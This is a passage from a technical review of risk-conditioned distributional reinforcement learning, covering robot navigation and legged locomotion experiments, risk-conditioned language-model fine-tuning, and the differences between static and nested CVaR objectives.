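where the actor chooses $a'$ at the same level $\alpha$. A slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the first quantile, which keeps training stable. With $N$ fractions $\tau_i$ and $N'$ fractions $\tau'_j$, the critic minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N'} \rho_{\tau_i}(\delta_{ij}),$$

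where $\rho_{\tau}$ is the quantile regression loss, slightly smoothed. Choi and colleagues used 16 fractions in each set. The actor maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Z_{\beta_\alpha(\tau_k)}(s,a;\alpha) - \kappa\log\pi(a|s,\alpha)\Big],$$

averaged over recorded states, the actor's own random choices and random risk levels. For CVaR, the distortion function is $\beta_\alpha(\tau) = \alpha\tau$, as in an implicit quantile network.

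The risk measure appears only in the actor's loss. The critic uses $\alpha$ to identify the policy whose returns it predicts, and it learns the whole distribution of those returns, including the good outcomes. The critic's error uses the same $\alpha$ for the prediction and its target, so each prediction assumes that the level will stay fixed from then on. If an operator lowers $\alpha$ halfway through a trip, the robot's earlier actions will have been based on predictions about a policy it no longer follows.

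During data collection, the algorithm draws a risk level $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. Choi and colleagues compared two ways of training on this data. The "stored" version trains on each step with the $\alpha$ used when the step was recorded, while the "resampling" version draws a new $\alpha$ every time it reuses a step. Resampling is valid because the environment's response to an action does not depend on the robot's risk level. The policy can therefore use a collision recorded at $\alpha = 0.9$ to learn how to act at $\alpha = 0.1$.

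Both networks receive $\alpha$ as 64 cosines, $\cos(\pi i\alpha)$, and multiply an encoding of these by an encoding of the robot's observations. Each level between 0 and 1 gets a different set of cosines. For the power measure, however, Choi and colleagues drew $\eta$ between −2 and 0, and the printed formula gives $\eta = -0.5$ and $\eta = -1.5$ the same cosines. A reimplementation can avoid this by first rescaling $\eta$ to between 0 and 1.

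### Navigation tests

Choi and colleagues trained the simulated wheeled robot for 5,000 episodes in 500 random environments, then tested it for 500 episodes in 50 environments not used in training. The robot had to pass a series of waypoints without hitting obstacles, and received a new goal whenever it reached one, until 1,000 steps had passed. The "narrow" sensor detected obstacles only in front, over an angle of about 86 degrees. The "sparse" sensor covered all directions but kept only every tenth reading. The table gives averages per episode for the resampling version with CVaR.

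| Agent | Narrow: collisions | Narrow: reward | Sparse: collisions | Sparse: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 403.9 | 0.19 | 487.8 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451.3 | 0.29 | 512.0 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452.0 | 0.42 | 507.6 |
| RC-DSAC, α = 1 | 1.15 | 458.8 | 0.55 | 505.2 |
| Ordinary SAC | 1.76 | 476.7 | 1.62 | 491.8 |

With the sparse sensor, each more cautious setting had fewer collisions. Collisions fell by about two thirds in all, while the reward fell by only 3 percent. With the narrow sensor, the most cautious setting had slightly more collisions than $\alpha = 0.5$ and earned 12 percent less reward than $\alpha = 1$. The small rise in collisions could easily be chance, since it is about 0.8 standard errors if the episodes were independent. The fall from 1.15 collisions to 0.67 is about 3.3 standard errors. These standard errors cover only the variation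 between test episodes. Choi and colleagues trained one agent per risk measure for each sensor and version, so the results do not show how much a second training run would differ.

RC-DSAC had fewer collisions than SAC, and much of that reduction did not depend on risk aversion. At $\alpha = 1$, where the policy maximizes the mean return, RC-DSAC had 0.61 fewer collisions than SAC with the narrow sensor and 1.07 fewer with the sparse one. Lowering $\alpha$ to its best value removed another 0.56 collisions with the narrow sensor and 0.36 with the sparse one.

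Results varied less with the risk level under the power measure. With the narrow sensor, collisions ranged from 0.48 to 0.68 across four levels of $\eta$ from −2 to −0.5, and rewards stayed between 507 and 515, well above those for CVaR. With the sparse sensor, the power measure also had few collisions, but its rewards were lower than CVaR's at most levels.

Resampling the risk level led to fewer collisions than storing it. Choi and colleagues averaged the results over the four settings at which they also trained separate DSAC agents. With the narrow sensor, the resampling version had 0.64 collisions per episode, the stored version 0.95 and the DSAC agents 0.91. With the sparse sensor, the figures were 0.26, 0.44 and 0.68, although resampling earned slightly less reward there. With resampling, two RC-DSAC policies, one for each risk measure, could therefore replace four DSAC agents without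 more collisions.

They also trained an agent that took the weight of the collision penalty as an input and maximized the mean return. Doubling the weight reduced collisions per episode from 1.60 to 1.58 with the narrow sensor and from 1.23 to 0.81 with the sparse one. Adjusting the risk level had a larger effect than adjusting the penalty, at least over the ranges they tried.

Each agent drove a real robot over a 53.7-metre course in an office twice, once in each direction. RC-DSAC had no collisions at $\alpha = 0.25$ and one at $\alpha = 0.75$, with times between 107 and 114 seconds. SAC collided five times. A DSAC agent trained only for $\alpha = 0.25$ never collided but took 141 and 128 seconds. Two runs per setting are too few to compare neighbouring risk levels, but they show that the policy could drive a real robot after training only in simulation.

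### A walking robot with adjustable caution

Legged robots are harder to control, and many researchers train them with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). PPO lets the current policy act for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those actions somewhat more likely. Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) added a quantile critic and a risk level to PPO in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. They tested the resulting algorithm, distributional PPO, on ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog.

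The fixed-quantile critic predicts returns $\theta_1(s), \dots, \theta_N(s)$ for each state, in ascending order. Training brings them closer to a target distribution, which the algorithm builds from observed rewards and the critic's prediction for the last recorded state. The loss is the energy distance,

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the prediction, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the target. It is zero only when the two distributions match. The Wang measure then turns the predicted returns into a single value for the state,

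$$V_\eta(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac{k}{N})-\eta\big) - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac{k-1}{N})-\eta\big)\Big]\,\theta_k(s).$$

During training, the algorithm drew $\eta$ uniformly between −1.5 and 1.5. The lower half of the returns has 93 percent of the weight at −1.5 and 7 percent at 1.5.

PPO needs an *advantage* for each action, an estimate of how much better it turned out than the policy's usual behaviour. Schneider and colleagues computed it from the risk-adjusted values:

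$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\eta(s_{t+1}) - V_\eta(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\nu\gamma)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

A robot about to step onto a stair may face a wide range of possible returns. At a cautious risk level, $V_\eta$ is low in that state, so the action that led there gets a low advantage, whereas the same action gets a high advantage at a bold level.

The number $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate relies on observed rewards rather than on the critic, and it also affects how cautious the policy becomes. At $\nu = 1$ all the intermediate values cancel, leaving the observed rewards, the value of the last recorded state and $-V_\eta(s_t)$. This last term is the same for every action in the state, so it does not change which actions training favours. The risk measure would then matter only through the value of the last recorded state, and everything before that state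 would count by its plain average. Two policies trained at $\eta = -1.5$ with different values of $\nu$ can therefore differ in caution.

In simulation, Schneider and colleagues first checked whether the distributional critic hurt performance. When they trained the policy to maximize mean return, it scored 27.62, against 27.86 for ordinary PPO and 21.1 for DSAC, which did not learn to walk properly. They then steered one risk-conditioned policy through an obstacle course. At the cautious setting, the robot walked slowly and descended steep stairs safely every time, but did not attempt to climb a 55-centimetre barrier or step into an 85-centimetre pit. At the bold setting, it always tried to climb the barrier and usually succeeded, but fell on most of its attempts at the stairs.

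The same pattern appeared in a larger simulated test with 72 robots on every patch of terrain. Robots at bolder settings followed the commanded speed more closely, but more of their episodes ended early. The total return was generally higher at cautious settings, possibly because the bold robots kept attempting high-reward moves that often failed. A version that used CVaR instead of the Wang measure had the lowest return of the distributional variants. Schneider and colleagues suspect that training was less stable because CVaR discards part of the distribution, which fits DSAC's failure on the ant task at $\alpha = 0.1$. But they trained only one policy per variant in this test.

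They also tried to make caution adjustable through the reward alone. One version of ordinary PPO took the reward weight on following the commanded speed, between 0 and 2, as an input. When the weight was 0, the robot learned to stand still. Another version applied the Wang measure to the separate reward terms and had much lower returns.

In the hardware test, the researchers commanded ANYmal 45 times to walk up a step at 1.2 metres per second. They counted an attempt as a failure if the robot did not get onto the step.

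| Step height | Setting | Refused | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 (25%) | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 (12.5%) | 6 (75%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| 27 cm | Bold | 0 | 3 (37.5%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 (85.7%) | 1 (14.3%) | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 (100%) | 0 |
| 41 cm | Bold | 0 | 7 (100%) | 0 |

The paper gives only percentages, which imply eight trials per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one, although the text gives the reverse. The sign of the risk level is also inconsistent, since positive values are cautious in the method section but −1.5 is labelled cautious in the hardware results. The table above follows the hardware labels, which match the observed behaviour.

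On the high step, which the robot never managed to climb, the cautious setting prevented most failed attempts. The robot refused six times under the cautious setting and never under the bold one. If the setting made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in 200 experiments. On the lower step, which the robot could climb, it failed one more time in eight trials under the cautious setting than under the bold one. It failed four of its six attempts under the cautious setting. The cautious setting made the robot refuse more often, but these trials give no sign that it climbed more safely once it had started.

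### Conditioning on a whole risk measure

RC-DSAC needs a separate policy for each family of risk measures, because its input is the parameter of one family. *Risk-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo, Park and Woo, 2024) instead trains a policy that takes a description of the risk measure itself. After training, an operator can choose CVaR, the Wang measure or any other weighted average of quantiles.

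An encoder network compresses a set of points from the risk measure's distortion function into a short list of numbers, which the actor and critic take as input. One of the numbers, $c$, is the function's average value. It equals 0.5 for the plain mean and $\alpha/2$ for CVaR, so lower values mean more caution. During training, the algorithm draws random lists for each episode and new ones at every update, as in the resampling version of RC-DSAC. It keeps $c$ below a cut-off because very optimistic measures can make training unstable. A decoder converts each random list back into a distortion function, which the actor's loss uses.

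The decoder has to produce a function that never decreases, but an ordinary network may not do so. A critic can have the same fault and estimate a 30 percent quantile that is higher than the 40 percent quantile. An average over the "lowest" fractions then no longer covers the lowest returns, so a cautious setting no longer works as intended. To prevent such crossings, Yoo and colleagues built both the decoder and the critics from operations whose output can only increase with their input, including multiplication by positive numbers. In a small test problem with known solutions, this reduced the error in the chosen actions for every risk measure they tried. Without it, only the policy for the plain mean was accurate.

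The baselines were RC-DSAC and a set of implicit quantile agents, each trained for a single risk measure. The scores below use the risk measure that each agent was set to follow.

- **Finance.** In a simulated stock market with low volatility, the new method scored 3.9 to 54 percent higher than the specialized agents. In a more volatile market the difference ranged from −6.8 to +47 percent. That range omits CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the new method also did better but the specialized agent had an outlying score.
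- **Driving.** A simulated toy car, which steered by a camera image, scored 16 to 54 percent higher than the specialized agents.
- **Locomotion.** In the simplest of three walking tasks, the new method and RC-DSAC both scored about 24 percent lower than the specialized agents. In the most complex one they scored about 53 percent higher.

Surprisingly, a general policy can beat agents trained for the exact risk measure used in the test. Yoo and colleagues think that random risk measures make the agent explore more during training, which helps in hard tasks and only adds noise in easy ones. The failure of the cautious DSAC ant supports this explanation. A risk-conditioned agent spends some training episodes at bolder risk levels, and resampling lets it learn from them how to act at cautious levels. But neither group tested exploration separately from the other effects of training on many risk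 levels.

### Language models and other recent work

The most detailed recent test of whether a policy works at levels it never trained on concerns language models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a model to take $\alpha$ as an input and to maximize the CVaR of a score for its responses. They needed no distributional critic, because the algorithm can sample several responses to the same prompt and score each one at once. They used another formula for CVaR,

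$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{v}\Big\{v - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(v-G,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

where $G$ is the score and the best threshold $v$ is its $\alpha$-quantile. For the delivery robot's route A at $\alpha = 0.5$, that threshold is 10 and the formula gives $10 - 2\times 0.1\times 30 = 4$, the same value as before. A second network learns the threshold for each prompt and level.

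Liu and colleagues trained the model at five risk levels, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2, then tested it at the four levels in between. For each test, they measured the CVaR of a safety score, where higher is better, on a benchmark of potentially harmful requests.

| Training of the model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned, one model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
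| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |

The single model almost matched the separate ones, although it had never trained at these levels. These results come from a model with only 70 million parameters, and the researchers ran further experiments on models of up to 8 billion. Writing the level into the prompt worked less well than using it to adjust some of the model's internal weights, even when the model had trained with such prompts.

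The third row weakens the case for an adjustable level on this benchmark. A model trained only at $\alpha = 0.1$ scored within 0.06 of the adjustable one in every column, so an operator could have used the fixed, cautious model instead. The test measured only harmfulness, so the scores would not reflect any loss of helpfulness from constant caution. The two models differed more on a task of writing positive film reviews, where the fixed one scored 0.79 and the adjustable one 0.90 at $\alpha = 0.8$.

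Liu and colleagues also proved a bound for risk levels between those used in training. If the model's CVaR is within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable at every training level, and neighbouring levels are at most $h$ apart, then at any level in the range it is within $\varepsilon + 2Lh$ of the best. The constant $L$ limits how quickly CVaR can change with the level. The bound covers only the score that the model maximizes, not other quantities such as the number of unsafe events.

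*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) raises a different problem with risk-conditioned policies in robot navigation, which is that a fixed risk level adapts poorly when conditions change. Other methods adjust the level automatically as the robot moves, but the paper argues that they depend on preset rules and on signals that may miss a hidden danger. Its own method treats the weights on the quantiles as uncertain and evaluates actions over a set of possible weightings.

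### Safety only through the reward

RC-DSAC and distributional PPO have no cost limit. In RC-DSAC, a collision subtracts 10 from the reward, as much as reaching the goal adds. For distributional PPO, Schneider and colleagues penalized collisions in proportion to the force of impact and added a reward for staying in operation. In both methods, the risk level changes how much low returns matter, whether they come from hitting something or from making little progress. A low $\alpha$ therefore makes the robot avoid both.

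The collision rate at a given risk level is therefore a by-product of training, which does not target any particular rate. If a building's owner had allowed the robot with the narrow sensor at most 0.6 collisions per episode, RC-DSAC would have met that limit at $\alpha = 0.5$ and exceeded it at 0.25, 0.75 and 1, going by the measured averages. Yoo and colleagues also found a gap between return and safety in the toy-car experiment, where RC-DSAC and the specialized agents had similar scores for the same risk measure but very different collision rates.

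Liu and colleagues recommend that operators in high-stakes fields restrict users to a validated range of $\alpha$ and log every choice. For the two robot methods, validating a range would require counting collisions at each risk level offered, because the training objective provides no limit to rely on.

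## Is the risk level that is set the risk that is taken over a whole episode?

With most of the algorithms described so far, the agent takes the action at each decision for which the return still to come has the highest CVaR. This differs from maximizing the average return over the worst half of all episodes, which an operator who sets $\alpha = 0.5$ may expect. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, reports that practitioners commonly work this way, applying a static risk measure to the remaining costs, given what they know so far.

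This *step-by-step rule* does not in general maximize the CVaR of the whole episode, even if the critic predicts every quantile perfectly.

### A two-step example

Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. It then chooses between a sure reward of 2 and a gamble that gives 0 or 6 with equal probability. Rewards are not discounted, and the choice looks the same to the agent whatever the first reward was.

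At $\alpha = 0.5$, the sure reward has a CVaR of 2. The worst half of the gamble is the outcome 0, so its CVaR is 0. The step-by-step rule therefore takes the sure 2. The episode then returns 2 or 12 with equal chance, so its CVaR is 2.

If the agent always gambles instead, the episode returns 0, 6, 10 or 16, each with probability one quarter. The worst half consists of 0 and 6, so the CVaR is 3. Gambling is therefore better by the measure the operator chose.

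The first reward alone decides which episodes belong to the worst half, because an episode that starts with 0 ends with at most 6, while one that starts with 10 ends with at least 10. After a bad start, every outcome of the second step counts equally towards the CVaR, so the agent should choose by the mean, which is 3 for the gamble. The step-by-step rule instead averages only the worst half of what can follow a bad start, which is the worst quarter of all episodes.

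The rule takes the sure reward at every $\alpha$ below 0.75. After a bad start, however, the sure reward is the better choice for the whole episode only when $\alpha$ is below 0.375. If $\alpha$ is between these two values, the agent is more cautious after a bad start than is best for the whole episode at that $\alpha$.

### Static and nested risk

Static risk applies the risk measure $\rho$ once, to the return of the whole episode:

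$$\rho\big(R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\big).$$

Nested risk, which many papers call dynamic risk, applies it at every step to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows:

$$\rho\big(R_0 + \gamma\,\rho(R_1 + \gamma\,\rho(R_2 + \dots))\big).$$

Static CVaR is *time-inconsistent*: a plan that is best at the start of an episode may no longer be best by the same measure later, even if nothing unexpected happens. In the example, the agent initially prefers a plan to gamble if it receives a reward of 0. Once it has received the 0 and applies $\alpha = 0.5$ to the remaining return, it prefers the sure 2. Nested risk avoids these reversals because it evaluates the start of the episode using the same values that guide later choices.

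But nested risk can be much more severe. For example, two fair coins that each pay 0 or 1 have a total of 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25. The worst half of outcomes contains all the zeros and half of the ones, so the static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0.5. The nested calculation first values the second coin at 0, the average of its worst half, and then values the first coin plus this 0 at 0 as well. With ten coins, the static CVaR is about 3.8, but the nested one is still 0, the worst possible total.

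For $N$ independent rewards, each normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the undiscounted values are

$$\text{static: } N\mu - c_\alpha\,\sigma\sqrt{N}, \qquad \text{nested: } N\mu - c_\alpha\,\sigma N,$$

where $c_\alpha$ depends only on the risk level and is about 0.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Over 100 steps, the nested calculation subtracts ten times as much. It would need a level of about 0.965 to give the same value as static CVaR at 0.5. The meaning of a nested level therefore depends on how many steps an episode has. If engineers make a robot decide twice as often, the same $\alpha$ can make it more cautious.

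Nested CVaR can be higher than static CVaR. Suppose a machine jams with probability 0.4 and returns 0. Otherwise it returns 0 with probability one sixth and 10 with probability five sixths. Half of all episodes return 0, so the static CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 0. The nested calculation gives 6.7 for the second stage, and therefore 1.3 at the start. A nested value therefore doesn't give an operator a guarantee about the worst half of episodes. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) gives examples of both errors.

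They also proved that the step-by-step rule can fail to find either the best static policy or the best nested one. To see how the rule differs from nested risk, suppose the agent can take a sure 0.25 instead of the two coins. Under the step-by-step rule, the agent calculates a CVaR of 0.5 from the full distribution of the total and takes the coins. Under nested risk, it values the coins at 0 and takes the 0.25.

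The rule can still reduce risk, as it did for DSAC on the easier of its two test tasks. The counterexamples prove that a gap can exist, but not that it is large in a typical robot task.

### When the critic predicts the wrong future

Changing the risk measure only after training adds a second problem, which Hoel and colleagues objected to. The critic still predicts returns for the policy used in training.

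Suppose that in the two-step example the agent may leave with a sure 2.5 before the first reward. Its critic learned from a policy that maximizes the mean and therefore always gambles. The critic predicts a return of 0, 6, 10 or 16 for staying. The CVaR of this prediction at $\alpha = 0.5$ is 3, which is more than 2.5, so the agent stays. But at the second choice, the cautious rule takes the sure 2 instead of gambling. The true CVaR of staying is therefore only 2, so the agent should have left.

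The same fault can make an agent too cautious. Suppose it has received the 0 and may now leave with a sure 1 before the second choice. The critic predicts that staying will bring 0 or 6, with a CVaR of 0, so the agent leaves. If it had stayed, it would have followed its own rule and taken the sure 2.

A risk-conditioned critic correctly predicts that staying at the start will return either 2 or 12, and the agent leaves with 2.5, even though staying and always gambling has a CVaR of 3. Training the critic on the right policy corrects its predictions but does not make the policy optimal over the whole episode.

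### Keeping track of the reward so far

To maximize static CVaR, the agent generally needs to know how the episode has gone. The standard method starts from the formula that Liu and colleagues used for language models,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_b\Big\{b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(b-Z)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ equals $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. For a fixed threshold $b$, the agent only has to minimize its average shortfall below $b$. Since this is an ordinary average, ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it, provided that the state includes the part of the threshold still to be reached. After a reward $r$, the remaining threshold changes from $b$ to $(b-r)/\gamma$. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that this one extra number is all an optimal policy needs to remember.

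In the two-step example with $b = 6$, the remaining threshold is still 6 after a first reward of 0. The sure reward would leave a shortfall of 4, and the gamble would leave an average shortfall of 3 (either 6 or 0), so the agent gambles. After a first reward of 10, the remaining threshold is −4, and neither choice leaves a shortfall. The average shortfall over all episodes is 1.5, and the formula gives $6 - 1.5/0.5 = 3$, the best possible CVaR.

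The table shows the best actions for four thresholds, and the value of the formula at four risk levels.

| Threshold b | After 0 | After 10 | Average shortfall | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | sure 2 | either | 0 | **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | gamble | either | 1.5 | 0 | **3** | 4 | 4.5 |
| 12 | gamble | sure 2 | 4.5 | −6 | **3** | **6** | 7.5 |
| 16 | gamble | gamble | 8 | −16 | 0 | 5.3 | **8** |

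The highest value in each column, in bold, is the best CVaR any policy can achieve at that level. Only the last calculation uses $\alpha$, so the actions and shortfalls do not depend on it. If training covers all thresholds, an operator can therefore choose a new $\alpha$ before an episode without retraining, and a program looks up the threshold with the highest value for that $\alpha$.

In the row for $b = 12$, the best plan at $\alpha = 0.75$ is to gamble after a reward of 0 and take the sure reward after a reward of 10. A policy that receives only the current state and $\alpha$ can't distinguish these two cases, so it reaches a CVaR of 5.3 instead of 6. RC-DSAC has this limitation unless the robot's observations reveal the reward so far.

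Good luck early in an episode can make an agent take more risk or less, depending on the remaining threshold. Lim and Malik note that an agent can take more risk once it has collected a large reward, while Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, write that it becomes more cautious after a favourable start. If every possible outcome is above the threshold, none causes a shortfall and the agent is free to take risks, as after a reward of 10 with $b = 6$. If some outcomes are above it and others below, the agent becomes cautious to avoid a shortfall, as after a reward of 10 with $b = 12$. If all outcomes are below it, the agent chooses by the mean alone.

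### What the extra number costs

Finding the right threshold is a separate problem. Lim and Malik describe a procedure that alternates between finding the best policy for the current $b$ and setting $b$ to the $\alpha$-quantile of that policy's returns. In the example at $\alpha = 0.5$, this procedure can get stuck. Starting from $b = 2$, the best policy takes the sure 2 after a bad start, and the 0.5 quantile of its returns is again 2, so the procedure stops at a CVaR of 2 and never reaches 3. Searching over all thresholds avoids this but requires learning about all of them.

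The remaining threshold can take any value, so the agent may have to experience the same situation under many thresholds before it acts well. Feedback also arrives late. Luo and Delage (2026) point out in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that every step in the extended problem has a reward of zero except the last, which subtracts the shortfall.

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread this feedback over the episode. In the notation used here, they replace each reward $r$ by

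$$\tilde r = (b)^+ - (b-r)^+,$$

where $b$ is the threshold remaining at that step. If rewards are never negative, each one counts in full until the total reaches the threshold, and any excess counts for nothing. With $b = 6$, a first reward of 10 counts as 6. The new rewards add up to the starting threshold minus the final shortfall, so they favour the same policies as the original problem.

The change also fixes a convergence problem in the older formulation, where repeated updates find the right values only if they start from a restricted set of functions. Among bounded functions, the only stable solution is zero everywhere, which cannot be used to choose actions. Muni and colleagues proved that their version converges to the correct values from any bounded starting guess.

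Their learning algorithm rounds the remaining threshold to a grid. It can update every threshold on the grid from a single recorded step, because the reward alone determines how each threshold changes. The bound on the rounding error is proportional to $1/\alpha$, so very cautious settings may need a finer grid.

Muni and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a grid of craters and sometimes moves in the wrong direction. The penalty was 1 for each step and 10 for each crater. One training run with 5,000 thresholds produced policies for levels from $\alpha = 0.01$ to $\alpha = 1$. At lower levels, the robot entered fewer craters and tended to take a longer, safer route. The results were least stable between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot's usual route changed. Among these methods, this is the clearest demonstration that the level of static CVaR can be changed after training,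 but the problem was small and the method used a table of values rather than a neural network.

### Cheaper and more general methods

Lim and Malik's agent learns one return distribution per state and action, instead of a separate one for every threshold, and tracks the threshold only to choose actions. In the two-step example, this works at $\alpha = 0.5$ because always gambling is optimal, so the best action does not depend on the first reward. Their proof covers only cases like this, where some optimal policy needs no memory, and they left open whether training always converges. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) raises the same objection and presents a method with a convergence proof that also handles other risk measures. Lim and Malik's critic learns the returns of the best policy for one $\alpha$, so changing the risk level requires more training.

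A static measure can also account for the rest of the distribution. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) maximizes *spectral risk measures*, another name for the coherent distortion risk measures. Each is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels. The algorithm replaces the single threshold with a curve, and alternates between fitting the curve to the predicted returns and finding the best policy for that curve. The state includes the reward so far and the accumulated discount.

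They proved that successive rounds never lower the algorithm's objective, a lower bound on the best achievable value, but they did not prove that the algorithm reaches that value. The curve depends on the chosen weights and the policy is learned for that curve, so an operator who wants different weights has to train again. Their actor-critic version extends the method to continuous actions and to learning from a fixed set of recordings, and it also learns one policy for each set of weights.

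In 2025, Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues published a broader framework called distributional dynamic programming. Muni and colleagues describe it as extending the state to solve many problems that depend on the whole return distribution, including static risk. As before, changing $\alpha$ for CVaR requires training that covers all the starting thresholds an operator might need.

Another approach trains without the critic, running a batch of complete episodes and updating the policy on only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. This targets static CVaR, but at $\alpha = 0.05$ it discards 95 of every 100 episodes, and the policy learns nothing from the successful ones. Luo and Delage add a term that rewards high quantiles in the tail, which lets the policy learn from all the data. They train for a single risk level and, for simplicity, use policies without memory, so a policy that tracks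 the reward may do better.

### A shortcut that failed

For several years, researchers thought they had an easier way to obtain static CVaR at every level. Instead of the reward so far, the agent would track a running risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. The idea rests on a correct formula for a fixed policy:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\zeta}\sum_s \zeta_s\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(Z \mid s).$$

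Here $p_s$ is the probability that the next state is $s$, and $\zeta_s$ is an altered probability of at most $p_s/\alpha$. In the two-step example at $\alpha = 0.5$, the minimum is reached when all the altered probability is on the bad start. The running level there becomes $0.5 \times 1/0.5 = 1$, which gives the plain mean, as found earlier.

In 2015, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar and colleagues used this formula to search for the best policy, and others built on their algorithm. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the search can fail no matter how finely it divides the range of risk levels.

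The counterexample has two equally likely starting states. In the first, the agent can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, it always receives 10. At $\alpha = 0.5$, taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and taking the gamble gives −14, so the best possible value is 0. The published method computes 4 because it chooses the best action separately for each set of altered probabilities before looking for the worst set, whereas a real agent has to commit to one action for all of them.

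Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value this method assigns to a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found a decision problem in which the best policies for $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same running level of 0.5, but must each take a different action there. A policy that chooses actions using only the state and the running level therefore cannot be optimal for all three.

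Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target risk level, and state that methods that track the reward so far also serve only one level. This is true of methods that learn for a single threshold, but the results of Muni and colleagues show that learning for all thresholds removes the restriction. Hau and colleagues confirm that their own counterexample does not affect methods that track the reward so far.

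They also proved that a similar decomposition does work for a single quantile of the return. A policy can then learn all quantile levels at once and update its level from the rewards it receives, so an operator can choose a new level before each episode. But a quantile does not measure how bad the outcomes below it are. Luo and Delage add that such policies may be hard to learn reliably with neural networks.

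### The case for nested risk

Nested risk needs no memory of past rewards. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains, its consistency over time means that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. It also has a Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is

$$D(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R + \gamma \max_{a'} D(S',a')\big).$$

Researchers still choose nested CVaR for these reasons. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it in tree search, which plans by simulating possible futures. The paper proves that after $n$ simulations, the expected error in the value at the start is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, apart from errors due to storing distributions approximately. This guarantee applies to the nested value, not to the CVaR of the total return.

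Nested risk may also suit an operator who changes the level during an episode. Suppose that in the two-step example the operator lowers $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.4 after a first reward of 0. Under static risk, this instruction is ambiguous. If 0.4 applies to the whole episode, including the reward already received, the agent should gamble, because 0.4 is above 0.375. If it applies only to the remaining return, the agent should take the sure 2. Under nested risk, the new level applies at every remaining step, and the agent takes the sure 2.

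The step-by-step rule also gives a clear answer here, but it has no objective for the whole episode, even if the level never changes. A nested policy has such an objective as long as the level stays fixed. To allow changes, designers would have to train the policy at every level an operator might choose. Even then, as with RC-DSAC, each value is calculated as if the level will not change again.

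## Can the learned tail of the distribution be trusted?

The comparison of static and nested risk assumed the critic's quantiles are correct. A real critic estimates them from data, and a cautious setting relies on the estimates supported by the least data. Of 1,000 observed returns, only the lowest 100 are used to estimate the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$, and only the lowest 10 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

### From quantile error to CVaR error

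Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, proved a limit on how far off the CVaR can be. Let $e(\tau)$ be the difference between the estimated and the true quantile at fraction $\tau$, and let $\delta$ be its root mean square over all fractions, so that $\delta^2 = \int_0^1 e(\tau)^2\,d\tau$. The error in the CVaR is the average of $e$ over the tail. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

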